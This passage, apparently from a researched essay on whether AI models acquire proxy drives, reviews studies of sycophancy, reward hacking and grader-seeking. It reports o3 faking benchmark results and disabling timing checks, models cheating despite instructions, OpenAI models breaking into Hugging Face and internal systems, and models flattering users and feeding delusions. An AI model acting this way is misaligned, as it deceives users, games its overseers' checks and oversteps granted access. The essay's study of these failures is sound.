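Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its other tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns. The model learned to be sycophantic because training rewarded it, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

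Faulty labels mostly explain this. Shapira and colleagues likewise attribute sycophancy in general to what raters prefer. They cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to choose answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

Raters can't be the whole explanation, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the pretrained model to the released one. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability that the model gave to each option. They then worked out how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one:

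lead = ln(*p*(own answer) / *p*(suggested answer))

A user's suggestion of a wrong answer changes the model's answer only if it outweighs the right answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested wrong answer 0.2, a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. A suggestion that shifts the log ratio by 1.5 toward the wrong answer will change the model's answer. After post-training, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6, and the same suggestion will fail. The post-trained model gives the user's opinion just as much weight, even though it looks less sycophantic.

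Measured this way, deference to a claim in the question was already present after pretraining. Every pretrained model moved further towards a claim from a professor than towards one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training often made these differences larger but rarely reversed them. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the released model ranked two suggestions in the same order as the pretrained model it came from. Nobody had yet rewarded the pretrained models for pleasing anyone, but they had read a great deal of text in which a professor's opinion is worth having.

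Giving in to an objection has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained model dropped them more often than its pretrained version did. Even on the 20 percent of questions they had been most sure about, the released models dropped between 6 and 52 percent of their correct answers.

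In one family, Tülu 3, the habit was strongest right after training on example answers, and the later preference training reduced it, so a preference for flattery among raters didn't create it there. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training did. One possibility is that users who object in the example conversations are usually right, and the assistant apologises and corrects itself. The models would then have learned to treat the objection as a proxy for a wrong answer, even if the labels were sensible. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the habit, since the models had just given the right answer with confidence.

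If that guess is correct, this is a closer match to sucralose than anything in OpenAI's account. But the main experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights, which answered with a single letter and didn't reason first.

Flattery in the everyday sense is harder to measure. A 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, summarised by Yao and colleagues, compared 11 models with people as sources of personal advice. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than the people did. Cheng and colleagues also found that datasets of human preferences reward such answers, so faulty labels probably explain much of the gap.

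### The person who needs sleep

Some people have become delusional during long conversations with a chatbot that encouraged their delusions. Soares argued on Clearer Thinking that models can identify the better response. If you ask a model whether such a person should get some sleep or be told they are the chosen one, it will recommend sleep. Yet models kept encouraging delusions after their developers had instructed them to stop.

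The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested a simpler explanation: developers trained the models to get good scores from users, and telling deluded people they are right gets good scores. Soares replied that the line is "a bit blurry". He asked Greenberg to suppose that none of the people who clicked thumbs up during training were losing touch with reality. The model would encounter people for whom flattery was dangerous only after release, so the clicks couldn't have taught it to treat them differently. His impression from all the cases is that models acquire shallow drives for proxies of what they were trained on.

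Whether Soares or Greenberg is right depends on whose ratings the developers used, which probably varies by model. If the raters were all mentally well, nobody rewarded the model for feeding a delusion, and Soares has found a real substitute. But the GPT-4o update used ratings from the general public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a condition that affected one user in 10,000 would affect 50,000 of them. Some of those people may well have clicked thumbs up when told they were chosen, so Greenberg's explanation looks better for that update.

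The evidence that the models know better is also incomplete. A question about psychosis names the condition, but in conversation the model has to recognise it from messages that may just sound excited. A model with no drive to flatter could therefore answer the question correctly and still fail the user because it didn't see what was happening. Showing the model its own conversation and asking what the user needed would help settle this.

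Anthropic's models have shown the same problem. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. OpenAI's o3 behaved best in those tests, but it was notorious for cheating on programming tasks.

### Cheating on tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found this out a few months earlier. One of its tasks asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the testing software for the correct answer, which the software had already worked out, and returned it. The program also disabled the step the software needed to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

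According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the researchers then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It said no ten times out of ten. (On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.) They also added various instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero gives the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with cheating |
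|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The rate depended heavily on the task. o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a second set, perhaps because it could read the scoring program. METR had paid people to get high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

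The racing boat had no concept of a race, but o3 could say what the user wanted and still cheated, so better concepts didn't remove the problem. However, models don't always describe what they do as cheating. A 2026 study by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero quotes, found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. People who pad their expenses justify it in much the same way, even though most of them could state the rule.

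Training had probably rewarded the cheating. METR points out that its tests give a model no reward, so the cheating must be a habit from training. OpenAI has published reasoning that its models wrote during training, which includes plans to fake a result to pass the test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) states this view in general terms, saying that the model maximises reward as intended, but "the reward we give it is not the reward we want."

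On that view, o3 is like the boat, except that o3 understood the intended task. Still, its habit persisted where it brought no reward and despite direct instructions against it, as one would expect of a taste.

In a more alarming case in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first passing each other messages and later using administrator powers. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed, patched the security holes and continued training.

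This resembles the book's prediction that a more capable system will create new options for itself. But training had apparently rewarded smaller break-ins earlier, so it isn't a clear example of a drive that appeared despite good rewards.

### When the labels are right

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn to cheat on programming tasks without faulty rewards. They had a model write solutions under an instruction that encouraged cheating, threw out every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed. Afterwards the model cheated more than it had before the training.

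The training examples included the model's written reasoning, which showed the effects of the encouragement to cheat. A later analysis found that the model mentioned a test case in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noticed in 20 percent that one of the tests was wrong. So the model was trained on honest solutions, some of which it had reached while thinking about how to satisfy the tests. Ordinary checks on outcomes would have passed all of these solutions. But ordinary training doesn't begin by encouraging a model to cheat, so this shows only that a model can learn a bad habit from examples with good outcomes.

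*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for the most general proxy a model could learn, which is whatever its grader will reward. As with the red barn, good grading can't reveal this proxy, so the researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research changed what the model believed.

They took two copies of a partly trained o3 and trained each a little further on invented documents. One set implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Each copy then faced programming tasks that forced it to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version of o3, and the copies broke the promise this often:

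| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copies mostly did what they thought the grader wanted rather than what they had learned their developers wanted, and they often stated this choice in their reasoning. In 14 programming tests, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved better.

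This is the best candidate so far for a model's equivalent of sucralose. The grader's approval had coincided with doing the job properly. When the two conflicted, the model chose approval and acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning, even though nobody had rewarded it for breaking this promise.

The case isn't conclusive, because the rest of o3's training probably included tasks that it could pass by cheating. Such tasks teach a model to pay attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw this in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points, and by 86 in a version trained in how to cheat. Faulty rewards evidently strengthen the taste, but it might also appear without them, because fair grading doesn't penalise it.

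### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its tests puts AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
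| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, and presumably all of them can identify cheating. If that were enough to determine their behavior, their scores would be similar. Something else that developers do, or fail to do, must account for most of the variation in scores. Differences in ability don't obviously explain it, because the studies Rogero reviews have conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

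The spread also shows that low rates are possible. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. Half a year later, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The two tests aren't comparable, but OpenAI probably changed something in between.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst for cheating.

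TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that an acceptable cheating rate is "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent gets 50 chances a day and cheats independently on each at the rate in the test, a rate of 0.8 percent means it will cheat at least once on about a third of days (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 0.33). At a rate of 4.1 percent, it will do so on about 88 percent of days.

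A low score could also mean that a model has learned to spot this sort of test. For that reason, Højmark and colleagues avoided telling models directly what the grader wanted. When they did tell GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and handed in the code that the user would prefer. Thaman found that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability tests.

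### Tasks that mark themselves

Much of this cheating seems to come from training on tasks that a computer can check, where no person judges the model's conduct. If such training is growing, human data have less influence on what a model does.

Reinforcement learning's share of training is growing, though the leading companies don't publish how they divide their computing power. xAI's charts for Grok 4, presented in July 2025, showed about as much computing power going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. Later that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than a tenth as much computing power as pretraining. Both figures cover more than checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues say the leading companies are still massively scaling up reinforcement learning, and they expect this to make models more attentive to graders.

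Developers could try to balance this with lessons in good conduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the idea on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating raised its cheating rate from 3 to 38 percent on a set of impossible problems, which can be passed only by cheating. Training other copies in good character beforehand didn't prevent them from cheating at programming. Filling about a quarter of each training step with questions on a written constitution, marked by an AI judge, didn't help either.

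On written tasks that looked nothing like programming, however, the copies with character training cheated about half as often as the copy without it. The training worked best on tasks very different from those where cheating had been rewarded. On one of the programming tests, it also made the remaining cheating harder for monitoring systems to catch.

This is roughly what we would expect from the comparison with the tongue. The models could still apply what they had learned about good conduct, but they cheated where cheating had often been rewarded.

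### A dozen candidates

Bentham's Bulldog asked which of an AI's behaviours is supposed to correspond to liking sex. Harms replied with a list of things that go along with good conduct in training but would be bad for a model to want for their own sake:

- being polite, telling people what they want to hear, and getting them to hit the like button;
- helping humans, solving mathematical problems, and using tools correctly;
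- refusing to reproduce copyrighted material;
- ending answers with a question, and stock phrases such as "This is extraordinary" or the contrast between what something is not and what it is;
- believing that it is still the year of training;
- meditating on spiritual bliss.

The items on the list are of different kinds. A wrong belief about the date isn't something a model pursues. Raters probably liked the politeness and the compliments, so those may only reflect the labels they gave.

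Even "helping humans" could lead a model to a substitute, much as a dog might care about having good owners. A model that wanted to help for the sake of helping might prefer people who always need help. Similarly, a model that wanted to solve mathematical problems could give itself an endless supply of easy ones.

The last item refers to Anthropic's 2025 observation that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, the conversation often drifted into gratitude and cosmic unity. Harms considers this the closest match to sex. As far as anyone has reported, no one set out to reward this behaviour, which supports his comparison. But the behaviour has little to do with any training target and doesn't seem to come at the expense of one.

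OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which appeared after Harms wrote, describes a stranger example. The company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. As Rogero explains it, OpenAI had built a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on those answers, and they picked up the habit. The habit did little harm, and the models had learned it from a reward, as with flattery. But nobody would have predicted goblins, just as the aliens who studied human evolution would not have predicted ice cream.

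### How optimists read the same cases

An optimist can point out that in nearly every case traced to its source, the model did something that had been rewarded. Users clicked on flattery, fake solutions passed tests, and a reward model gave high scores to mentions of goblins. These cases don't suggest that the model has hidden wants of its own, and they give developers something to repair.

Repairs do seem to work. OpenAI reported substantial improvements in sycophancy with GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after the GPT-4o affair. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks and found that when a model starts cheating depends on the training recipe. Cheating starts earlier if the model makes more attempts at each problem, and it gets worse if easy problems come before hard ones. A method for predicting the onset from the recipe was typically off by about 11 percent,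 and changes based on this method delayed the onset by 97 percent while improving the model's work. The changes delayed cheating rather than eliminating it, but a fault that developers can predict is much less frightening than the one in the book.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that reinforcement learning has already produced agents that "only slip up rarely", whereas animals often fail to maximise their fitness even in the environment they evolved in. Harms thinks the comparison is unfair because animals live in a far messier world than most of these agents.

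In reply to the argument from progress, Soares says that developers are hiding the problem. He argues that if you train a tangle of drives to look helpful, it will look helpful, and if you retrain it when it misbehaves, you get a different tangle. He cites Elon Musk's attempt to make Grok less "woke", after which it called itself MechaHitler.

METR worries more specifically that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. There is some experimental evidence that models learn to do this. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find and close loopholes, so that cheating no longer earns reward.

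That remedy would also help to settle the argument. If models learn to follow the grader because their training is full of loopholes, a model trained only on tasks without loopholes should not follow the grader when it rewards something the developers don't want. If Soares is right, the model might still follow the grader, because approval and good work would have gone together in every training task. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish these outcomes, but someone would first have to build a large set of tasks that a capable model can't cheat on.
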